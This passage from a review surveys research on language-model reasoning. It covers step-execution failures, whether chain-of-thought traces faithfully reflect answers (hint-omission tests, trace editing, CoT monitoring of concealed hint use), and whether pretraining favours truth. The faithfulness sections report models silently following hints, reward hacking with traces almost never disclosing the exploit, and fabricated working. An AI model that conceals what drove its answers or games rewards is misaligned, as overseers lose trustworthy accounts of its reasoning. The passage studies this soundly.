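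The broader claim about fundamental barriers has not held up well. The 2025 experiments established limits for particular models, and even then those limits differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with the kind of small River Crossing puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to solve. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities verified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that a mathematician had found with the help of AI. Failure at eight disks was a poor guide to what later models could achieve, but it remains a good example of how a model can know a rule without applying it reliably.

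### Carrying out a given plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argued that such failures come from carrying out a plan, which they call execution, and shouldn't count as an inability to reason. To test execution alone, they gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to devise a plan.

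Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they answered without writing out their reasoning, even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge.

The models also got worse as they went along. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. A model trained to continue text plausibly may treat a string of wrong totals as a pattern to follow. Greater size didn't remove this effect, but Qwen3 models trained to reason at length were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.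 Their reasoning traces didn't refer back to those answers.

Reasoning models could also add up much longer lists in a single reply. The longest list GPT-5 could add up with at least 80% accuracy had 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected mistake per ten thousand words. However, adding numbers is more forgiving than the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add them in any order and in separate groups.

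*LEAD* (2026) returned to the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the best strategy in the prompt. Models had to write the position after each move, so the researchers could distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the board. Many failures came from execution. In one method, the model saw only the current position and produced one move at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split up the task, but they asked for several moves at once and didn't supply the strategy.

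Distinguishing planning from execution helps a developer choose a remedy, such as handing execution to a program or dividing it into separate requests. But it doesn't show that the models reason reliably. A wrong total is an invalid step whether or not the model had the right plan, and it gives the user a wrong answer.

### Model size and manageable length

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how the length of problem a model can handle grows with the model's size. The study used five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger R1. The models added lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, decided whether a string had an odd or even number of ones, and found the item at a given position in a list. There were 100 problems at each length,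 from 2 to 500 items.

The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the length $n$:

$$p(n)=p_\infty+(p_0-p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance for a problem of length zero, $p_\infty$ is the level the chance approaches for very long problems, and $\nu$ sets how quickly it falls. At length $\nu$, the model has lost about 63% of its initial advantage over $p_\infty$. For addition, $\nu$ rose from 26 numbers in the smallest model to 364 in the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied $\nu$ by about 1.6, so doubling $\nu$ took roughly 2.7 times as many parameters. Correct answers from larger models weren't consistently shorter.

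Requiring high reliability drastically shortens the lists a model can handle. If the largest model's curve started at 100% and approached zero, it would stay above 90% for lists of up to 38 numbers, but above 99% only for lists of up to three. The fitted curve may well underestimate accuracy on such short lists, but any exponential decline has this general shape.

All five models learned to imitate the same teacher, so this comparison isolates size better than most. It doesn't isolate size completely, because DeepSeek built the four smaller models on Qwen and the largest on Llama. Laber and colleagues also caution that results may differ for other model families and tasks.

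### Where a failure comes from

Solving problems much longer than any in the training data is good evidence of a stable procedure, because remembered fragments are unlikely to fit together correctly so many times. Failures are harder to interpret. Laber and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model was still reasoning after 75,000 tokens, which is sensible for measuring performance, but reaching that limit doesn't show that the model made a faulty inference. On the yes-or-no bracket task, the larger models' accuracy fell to the 50% expected from guessing, while the smaller models' accuracy fell close to zero because they often gave no answer.

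A record of individual moves can help narrow down why a model failed. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, without a long reasoning trace, at the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. The first 22 moves were correct. On move 23, the model placed disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. In the shortest solution, the smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn, so the model had lost the method's alternating pattern as well as the position of a disk. At move 63, its output stated that all the disks had reached their destination. A six-disk puzzle takes 63 moves, which suggests that the model was partly following a memorized solution to a smaller puzzle. A test that checked only whether the puzzle was solved would give this attempt a zero, the same score as an attempt with a single error on move 120.

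## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A program can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi, but most reasoning traces are ordinary prose, which is harder to check. Even a trace without mistakes can mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. Similarly, a student who copies an answer from the back of a textbook can write out correct working that leads to it. If the book has a misprint, the same student will write out working for the wrong answer. A teacher couldn't have predicted this from the student's earlier working, because the student didn't use that working to get the answer.

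A model's written reasoning could justify an answer the model had already chosen, or omit a shortcut that the answer depends on. Researchers therefore ask whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, and whether that reasoning faithfully describes what produced the answer. The blog post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) points out that neither property guarantees the other. A model might work out an answer internally and then accurately describe how it did so, in which case changing the description wouldn't change the answer. Or the answer might follow entirely from the written steps, while an unmentioned clue in the prompt determined which steps the model wrote.

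### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They identified patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, then traced how these patterns affect one another and the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises what they found when the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

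The model ran two processes in parallel, one that estimated the sum roughly and one that worked out the last digit exactly. It then combined the results. For example, if the estimate puts the sum somewhere from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

When Claude was asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it. The false description therefore needn't involve deception. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and also found a method unlike the one taught in schools. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, and the researchers propose that the models add by rotating the helix, much as one adds hours on a clock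 face.

Claude gave its description after the answer, so the description couldn't have helped produce it, but in two other cases the model wrote a trace that could have helped. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and its internal activity included that step. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it. Given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that would lead to the hinted answer. The same model can therefore write both faithful and invented working. But the method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, and it takes hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words, so researchers can't yet use it to check long traces.

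### Clues that the trace leaves out

An easier test is to plant a hint and check whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then examined the traces where the hint had changed the answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

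Further training with outcome rewards increased disclosure only modestly before levelling off. Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers didn't intend. As models learned to exploit the hints through reinforcement learning, their traces still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and in 69.7% of them the traces contained an acknowledgment of the hint. This rate depended on the type of hint and on the model, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with almost no relation to model size.

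| What the prompt contained | Share of traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| A claim that the model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| The opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| Tags that appeared to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expected | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Some of the variation may come from the method, which counts every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint. Models sometimes change their answers for other reasons, and in those cases there is no influence from the hint for the trace to include. The claim about an earlier conversation changed only about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for unauthorised access, so chance switches could account for more of its low score.

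DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the two studies judged acknowledgment differently. Classifying Young's transcripts a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The figures are therefore poor estimates of a model's general faithfulness, though there were many omissions in every version of the test.

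A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of these apparently unfaithful traces are only incomplete, since a trace can omit one influence and still describe the others accurately. This is a fair objection to calling such traces fabricated, but an omission still matters if the missing influence decided the answer.

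Planted hints are artificial, but similar problems occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, 2025) describes models that answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. On problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, models sometimes took clearly illogical shortcuts in their written reasoning, or made errors that they later corrected without comment.

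### Tasks that need the trace

A model can follow a hint that gives the answer without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. Emmons and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models with hints that required a calculation, and found that the models either ignored the hints or worked them out in writing. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, using questions that each model could usually answer correctly.

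One of Dhoot's hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing the sum by four. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to C. With simple hints, every model silently chose the hinted option more often than it would have without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that needed a calculation, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that followed the hint wrote out the calculation.

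This doesn't prove that hard tasks make models disclose their reasoning, since a model may ignore a complicated hint because it can't decode it or doesn't try to. But Dhoot found that models usually wrote out their decoding even when they could have done it silently. No combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%. This unnecessary disclosure may partly result from training, and different training could remove it.

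In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tracked models' confidence in their answers as the reasoning traces grew. On commonsense and analytical questions, models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model often changed their first answer while reasoning. Some unfaithful traces also changed the model's confidence, so a trace can influence an answer without fully explaining it. By contrast, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research on "performative" traces, which continue long after the model has settled on its answer.

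### Editing the trace

Researchers can test more directly whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Kaplan and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning and paraphrased it. Models relied heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

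Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that task difficulty explains much of this variation. They took traces that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When they changed a number or an operation in a step of the reasoning on a school mathematics problem, Gemma-2-9B went on to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time. On a harder arithmetic task with many steps, it did so 64.5% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 12% and 78%.

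Jia and Mu's figures for other kinds of task are less reliable. Two people checked a sample of the results and found that, on a set of hard reasoning questions, many of the answers classed as following the error had ignored it. By their count, the error led to a wrong answer in 24% of a random sample of these questions, compared with 15% for exam questions and none for school mathematics. The three kinds of task rank in the same order as in Jia and Mu's figures, but the differences are smaller.

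If a model still answers correctly after a mistake is inserted into its written reasoning, it may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have read it and corrected the mistake. Jia and Mu had a second model sort these cases, and the share it classed as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave it.

Models trained to reason at length recover much more often. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine of them on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in each trace, had the model finish each edited version eight times, and counted the model as robust on a problem if at least five answers were right. Most models scored close to perfect for nearly every kind of edit, though the smallest did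 worse and early edits did more harm.

Recovery often made the trace longer. The table compares the smallest model with one of the largest.

| Edit | Change in length, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Change in length, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | +14% | +8% |
| Paraphrase the trace so far | −37% | −44% |
| Replace a step with a Wikipedia paragraph | +665% | +167% |
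| Insert random characters | +111% | +6% |
| Add a wrong step | +32% | +16% |
| Insert a false mathematical fact | +66% | +18% |
| Replace a step with the start of an unrelated trace | +146% | +35% |

Paraphrasing, which left the content intact, lowered accuracy most consistently. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a trace express doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". The proportion rose sharply after most edits, as models detected a problem. Paraphrasing removed many of these phrases, and the model continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 8% of its sentences. It then wrote less and made more mistakes. Adding "Wait" after an edit helped most when the edit had introduced an unrelated trace. On logic problems, it raised the share on which models were robust by 20 percentage points when the edit came early.

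Paraphrasing the reasoning changed the answers, which is good evidence that the text helps determine them. But it also means that the answers depend on more than the logical content of the steps. Another test suggests that the quality of the steps may matter less than which model continues from them. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model continued edited traces that QwQ-32B had begun, it was robust on 67% of the problems, only slightly more than the 65% with its own traces. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% even when continuing the small model's traces.

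Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On school mathematics, a deletion changed o4-mini's answer 88% of the time but Claude Opus 4.6's only 5%. Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of these problems right with written steps and 2% without them, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" because writing out steps helps, although no particular step seems to matter.

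Their test can underestimate how much a model uses its reasoning. If two steps independently support the answer, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged even if the model used both. A model can also fill in a missing line of arithmetic from the lines around it. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes individual steps matter, but they classified Grok-4's training partly by its behaviour in the test, which makes the argument somewhat circular. They also cite a study by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made traces 10 to 14 points less faithful without reducing accuracy.

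### Training on traces from the wrong problem

If traces help because they teach a model a procedure, training on irrelevant ones should ruin its performance. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The correct traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest value of

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

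where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to square $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance from there to the goal. Each line of a trace records a square that the algorithm has found or finished exploring, so a program can check whether the whole trace is valid.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from correct traces, while others learned from the same mazes and solutions but with each trace taken from a different maze. The researchers then trained all the models further with reinforcement learning. The table gives results on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on.

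| Training data | Correct paths before reinforcement learning | Correct paths after | Valid traces among correct paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97%, 98% |
| Mazes without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Mazes with loops, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81%, 43% |
| Mazes with loops, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

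A model trained on the mazes without loops but with no traces found a correct path only 10% of the time. Traces therefore helped a lot, even though the swapped ones contained nothing useful about the maze being solved. In the third row, reinforcement learning produced many more correct answers, while the share with a valid trace fell by almost half. The outcome reward depended only on the path, whereas a process reward would also have depended on the trace.

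Even the models trained on correct traces hadn't fully learned the algorithm. In a separate experiment with less training data, a model solved 68% of mazes in the range of difficulty it was trained on, and 88% of those solutions had valid traces. It solved 16% of the hardest mazes, and only about half of those solutions had valid traces.

The extra tokens may help by giving the model more room to compute, whatever words they contain. The network can work on the maze internally at each token while its output follows a learned format. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, can also improve performance on some reasoning tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues found that consistency mattered. Accuracy fell when they swapped only a small share of the traces and recovered as they swapped more.

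These experiments used small models and a single type of task, and the checker rejects a whole trace for one error. The researchers report broadly consistent results from further training of Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to stop treating traces as thoughts, describes a similar result in question answering, where training on incorrect traces led to more right answers than training on correct ones. The traces that people found easiest to follow also didn't produce comparable accuracy. These results don't show that an edited or irrelevant trace would work equally well in every task, since a model that has to carry a running total through a thousand additions can't make much use of a total from a different list.

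### Computation or the appearance of reasoning

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. By that standard, the maze models trained on swapped traces don't reason in their traces, even when they find good paths. Results on easy tasks also support the sceptical reading. Models can usually solve a school mathematics problem even when a step in their written reasoning is corrupted, and deleting a sentence from GPT-5.4's explanation of whether a review is positive changed its verdict only 0.1% of the time.

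The case that a model uses its written trace to compute is strongest when a problem has too many dependent steps for the model to do internally. Examples include long arithmetic and hints that need decoding, and the theorems on transformers explain why such tasks exist. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends treating a trace as a scratchpad rather than a story about the model's reasoning. This description is more useful because notes can be essential to a calculation and still leave out much of it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds that some of the relevant computation may stay internal even when a model needs its trace.

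A trace may also contain useful signals apart from its meaning. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertain five small models were at each token and used the pattern to predict whether the final answer would be right. On school mathematics, the best predictor ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one about 81% of the time, and it did almost as well from only the first 300 tokens. But on logic puzzles, it did little better than chance for two of the models.

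Greater capability won't necessarily make traces more faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* finds no clear evidence that larger models give more faithful explanations, and more capable models can do more without a trace. In Dhoot's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without one, while most of the other models needed it. If a later model no longer needs a trace for a task, the trace it writes is weaker evidence of how it got its answer.

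For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the written reasoning produced the answer. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of its origin, so a reader who can check every step doesn't need to know whether the model relied on those steps. But a doctor who asks a model for a second opinion needs to know both whether the written argument is medically sound and whether the model would have recommended the same treatment if the prompt hadn't mentioned the doctor's preference.

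## Whether learning to predict text favours truth

A doctor might wonder whether a model would give the same advice without a hint in the prompt. That is a question about what governs the model's answers. According to one philosophical argument, which starts from an idea about human belief, truth can't govern them, because a system that learned to predict text doesn't aim to get things right.

### The aim of belief

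Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth. Engel (2005), in *Truth and the Aim of Belief*, distinguished causal, normative and intentional readings of this slogan. On the causal reading, beliefs normally carry information about the world, so someone who believes it is dry outside tends to stop believing it when they see rain. On the normative reading, a belief is correct only if it is true, so people ought to believe only what is true. On the intentional reading, people form beliefs in order to have true ones.

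Engel considers the causal reading right but incomplete, defends the normative one and rejects the intentional one. Someone who guesses also wants to be right, but a guess needs much less evidence than a belief, so wanting the truth can't be what makes something a belief. People can also believe that it is raining without thinking about truth as a goal. Engel adds that the proper standard for belief is knowledge, because a lucky guess can be true and still fall short.

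Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that goals and values influence human judgement, whereas language models have no such aims and their computation comes from minimising prediction error. In their view, reinforcement learning from human feedback only adjusts a model's statistical tendencies, and a larger model estimates probabilities better but does not aim at truth any more than a smaller one does. They see no internal difference between true and false continuations, since a model draws both from the same distribution.

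Hicks and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024, arguing that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for whether it is true. Fisher agrees that language models can bullshit. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) objects that the charge has implausible implications, and uses philosophical theories of function to describe what the models do.

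### Reliability without an aim

A process can be reliable without aiming at anything. A kitchen scale is useful to a cook because its reading depends on the weight of the flour. A model's lack of an aim therefore doesn't establish that it will often be wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would accept this, since they think the problem remains even when a model's answers are accurate. They worry that people will accept conclusions that nobody has evaluated. This serious concern is about how people justify their beliefs, not how often models make mistakes.

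A defender of the argument could reply that the scale's makers designed it to respond to weight, while pretraining adjusts a model to respond to patterns in text. But later training can select for accuracy, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does. Even if the result is only a statistical tendency, a strong tendency to be right is most of what a user needs. The weakness of this training is in how answers are checked. If the answer key contains a mistake, training will select for that mistake, and if human raters prefer confident answers, it will select for confidence.

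Even human inference may lack the aim that the argument requires. Vermaire (2024), in *Judgment's aimless heart*, describes asking a friend, Winifred, to buy gin for a dinner party. Winifred recalls that it is Sunday and that local stores don't sell liquor on Sundays, and infers that she can't buy the gin. Vermaire denies that Winifred draws this conclusion to believe something true.

The argument assumes that to do one thing for the sake of another, a person must think the first is a way of doing the second. Someone who raises a hand at an auction in order to bid, for example, must think that raising a hand is a way of bidding. Likewise, to aim at truth in concluding that she can't buy gin, Winifred would have to regard believing this as a way of believing the truth. But she could regard it that way only if she already thought she couldn't buy gin, and she came to think that through the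 inference itself. Even if she also believes that this form of reasoning generally leads to the truth, she would still have to work out that it supports this conclusion, and the same problem would arise for that step.

In Vermaire's view, people aim at truth through the activities around an inference. Winifred, for example, asks herself the question, tries to remember the stores' opening hours and double-checks what day it is because she wants to get the answer right.

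If Vermaire is right, a model's lack of an aim at each step doesn't distinguish it from a person. But Vermaire still thinks that human inference follows the evidence and that human inquiry is an attempt to find the truth. A sceptic could therefore ask whether a model's conclusions follow the evidence, and whether it searches and checks in ways that lead to the truth. Reasoning models often stop to check their work, which looks like inquiry. It would take experiments, not a definition of belief, to find out whether they would keep checking if careless answers earned a higher reward.

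Experiments can also test the claim that text prediction treats true and false continuations alike, for example by training a model on equal amounts of both.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem came from the same false rule, as if a pupil forgot to carry in every sum.

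Krestnikov began with the idea that a model learns by compressing its data. A rule has a short description whether it is true or false, but a model would have to memorise random errors one at a time. If models do learn this way, training them to predict text should favour correct solutions over random errors but not over a consistent false rule.

Researchers usually test for such a preference by checking whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. This is misleading when errors can take several forms. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to the right answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones. The right answer wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for right answers over wrong ones as a group. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have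 produced:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%. The table gives this share for both kinds of error. Its last column shows how often the correct solution won the usual comparison when the errors were random.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against a consistent false rule | Comparisons won against random errors |
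|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

The largest model favoured correct solutions over random errors, and its 59.0% is close to the 59.4% Krestnikov found with a second collection of problems. But this preference is only nine points above the neutral value, and the usual comparison makes it look about four times as large. Correct solutions had no advantage over ones that followed the consistent false rule, at any model size.

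Small models give some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, and the share counts all of these as wrong, so the figures below 50% don't show that models favoured errors. On a related set of problems with no false rule in the training text, the largest model gave correct solutions a 99.7% share, but the smallest gave them only 64.1%. The consistent rule also produced slightly shorter solutions, which tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the correct ones had shares between 46.7% and 49.3%.

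Ordinary prose gave a similar result. Krestnikov took paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs, the models preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

### Withdrawn claims and an exception

An earlier version of the paper claimed that models favour the truth more strongly when the false system is more complex. In one experiment, Krestnikov used two false rules instead of one and chose between them at random for each problem. The correct solution had won 47% of comparisons with one false rule, and it won 79% with two. But its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule only split the probability of error between two wrong answers.

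Another experiment used a single false rule that added a constant to a product, with the constant chosen from a table of up to 64. Correct solutions again seemed to do better as the table grew, but the gain again disappeared when Krestnikov counted all the possible wrong answers. Krestnikov withdrew the claim about complexity, along with claims that the preference for truth exists at every model size and that correct solutions do worse than chance against consistent errors.

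The simplest rule in this experiment is an exception to the main finding. It had only one constant, so it was perfectly consistent and gave one wrong answer per problem, but correct solutions still had a 55.6% share in the largest model. The rule affected only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why this rule lost to correct solutions when the other consistent rules didn't.

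A further experiment suggests that models give correct solutions less probability when the errors in their training text are predictable. Krestnikov scored models against the same set of roughly 17 possible wrong answers per problem, but varied the method of choosing among them for the training text. A model with 474 million parameters gave correct solutions 54.9% of the probability when the choice was random, and 43.4% when a digit in the problem determined it, so that the model could learn to predict the error. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed a similar difference.

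The model still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong answer selected by the false system's rule, with 65.1% when only those two were compared. It may have become less certain of the arithmetic and spread more of its probability over other wrong answers. Krestnikov couldn't tell from the saved results whether this had happened.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Random errors also allow the correct answer to be the most common one even when most documents are wrong. Suppose 40% of documents answer a question correctly and the other 60% are divided equally among twenty different mistakes. Each mistake appears in only 3% of the documents, so a model that always picks the most probable answer will be right. If the 60% all repeat the same mistake, the model will be wrong.

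Krestnikov's results fit this pattern. When the largest models wrote their own solutions, always choosing the most probable next token, they solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on a consistent false rule. When solutions that followed a false rule outnumbered correct ones four to one, models preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

This explains how a text predictor can be more accurate than many of the people who wrote its training data. The advantage applies to errors that vary, as typing errors and faulty memories tend to, but not to consistent ones such as myths and propaganda. Real falsehoods, however, are less isolated than Krestnikov's rules. A myth about chemistry conflicts with many reports of experiments, and a model trained on enough of those reports might predict the truth more easily than the myth.

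The preference for correct answers might also depend on a model's design. Krestnikov found it in models with the newer Qwen3 architecture, but a GPT-2 model of about the same size gave correct solutions a share of only 51.2%. These results show that pretraining can favour correct answers over equally common errors, contrary to the strongest version of the indifference argument, but may do nothing to remove a consistent falsehood. They don't establish how strongly a commercial model favours truth.

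### How truth can become readable inside a model

A model might represent the difference between true and false statements without favouring the true ones. As it processes a sentence, its internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. In many models, a flat boundary through this space separates most true statements from most false ones. A linear probe is a classifier that finds such a boundary from labelled examples.

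Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a reason why text prediction would produce this arrangement. They suggest that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A page that describes the moon landing as a hoax, for instance, is likely to contain other falsehoods. In a collection of news articles with labelled event descriptions, they found that two descriptions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. Keeping track of whether a text has been truthful so far would therefore help a model predict the rest of it.

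To study this, Ravfogel and colleagues created sequences of four items: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the program picks both at random. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading lowers a model's average loss on the last item by

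$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The benefit peaks at one bit when $\rho=0.5$. It is only about 0.08 bits at $\rho=0.99$, because false sequences are rare.

The researchers then worked out how a transformer with a single layer could detect a false statement. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of subject $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject to which attribute $y$ belongs. After reading $x$ and $y$, the model's internal state includes

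$$v=-\alpha_1e_x+\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}+\beta_1u_{g(x)}-\beta_2u_y,$$

where each $e$ is a direction that stands for a subject, each $u$ is a direction that stands for an attribute, and the four coefficients are positive. In effect, "France" adds its stored attribute, "Paris", and subtracts "France". The word "Paris" then adds "France" and subtracts "Paris". If all the coefficients are 1, everything cancels and $v$ has length zero. If the text has "Rome" instead, nothing cancels, since the sum contains "Italy" and "Paris" with a plus sign and "France" and "Rome" with a minus sign. Its length is then 2.

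This difference in length isn't enough for a linear probe. The true statements are near a central point and the false ones lie in many directions around it, so no flat boundary separates them. But transformers also rescale their internal states to a standard length, a step called layer normalisation.

Suppose every state also has a fixed part of length 1, at right angles to $v$. Normalisation rescales each state to a total length of 1, which leaves the fixed part at length 1 for a true statement but shrinks it to $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, for a false one. A boundary at 0.7 separates the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their one-layer model has such a boundary at the first attribute with normalisation, as long as $\alpha_1\alpha_2+\beta_1\beta_2$ isn't zero, and has none without it. Normalisation also makes the model predict the second attribute more confidently after a true statement.

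When the researchers trained a more flexible one-layer model with $\rho=0.99$, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on sentences about real facts went through the same two stages. The separation didn't appear if the flexible model never saw a false sequence, so a model may gain nothing from representing truth if every falsehood is removed from its training text.

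Ravfogel and colleagues found related behaviour in Llama3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. A linear probe was over 95% accurate at identifying true statements about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability the model gave to the correct answer was less than a quarter of what it was after two true ones. When the researchers shifted the model's internal states in the direction from false statements to true ones, this probability tended to rise, even after false sentences.

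They present their mechanism as one possible route to such a signal, and larger models may use others. In their experiments, "true" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training text. If most of the text contained the same misconception, this mechanism would mark it as true.

### Doubts about truth probes

The main obstacle to testing truth-directedness is finding out which statements a model represents as true, and a reliable truth probe would remove that obstacle. But *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that most existing probes rest on three faulty assumptions.

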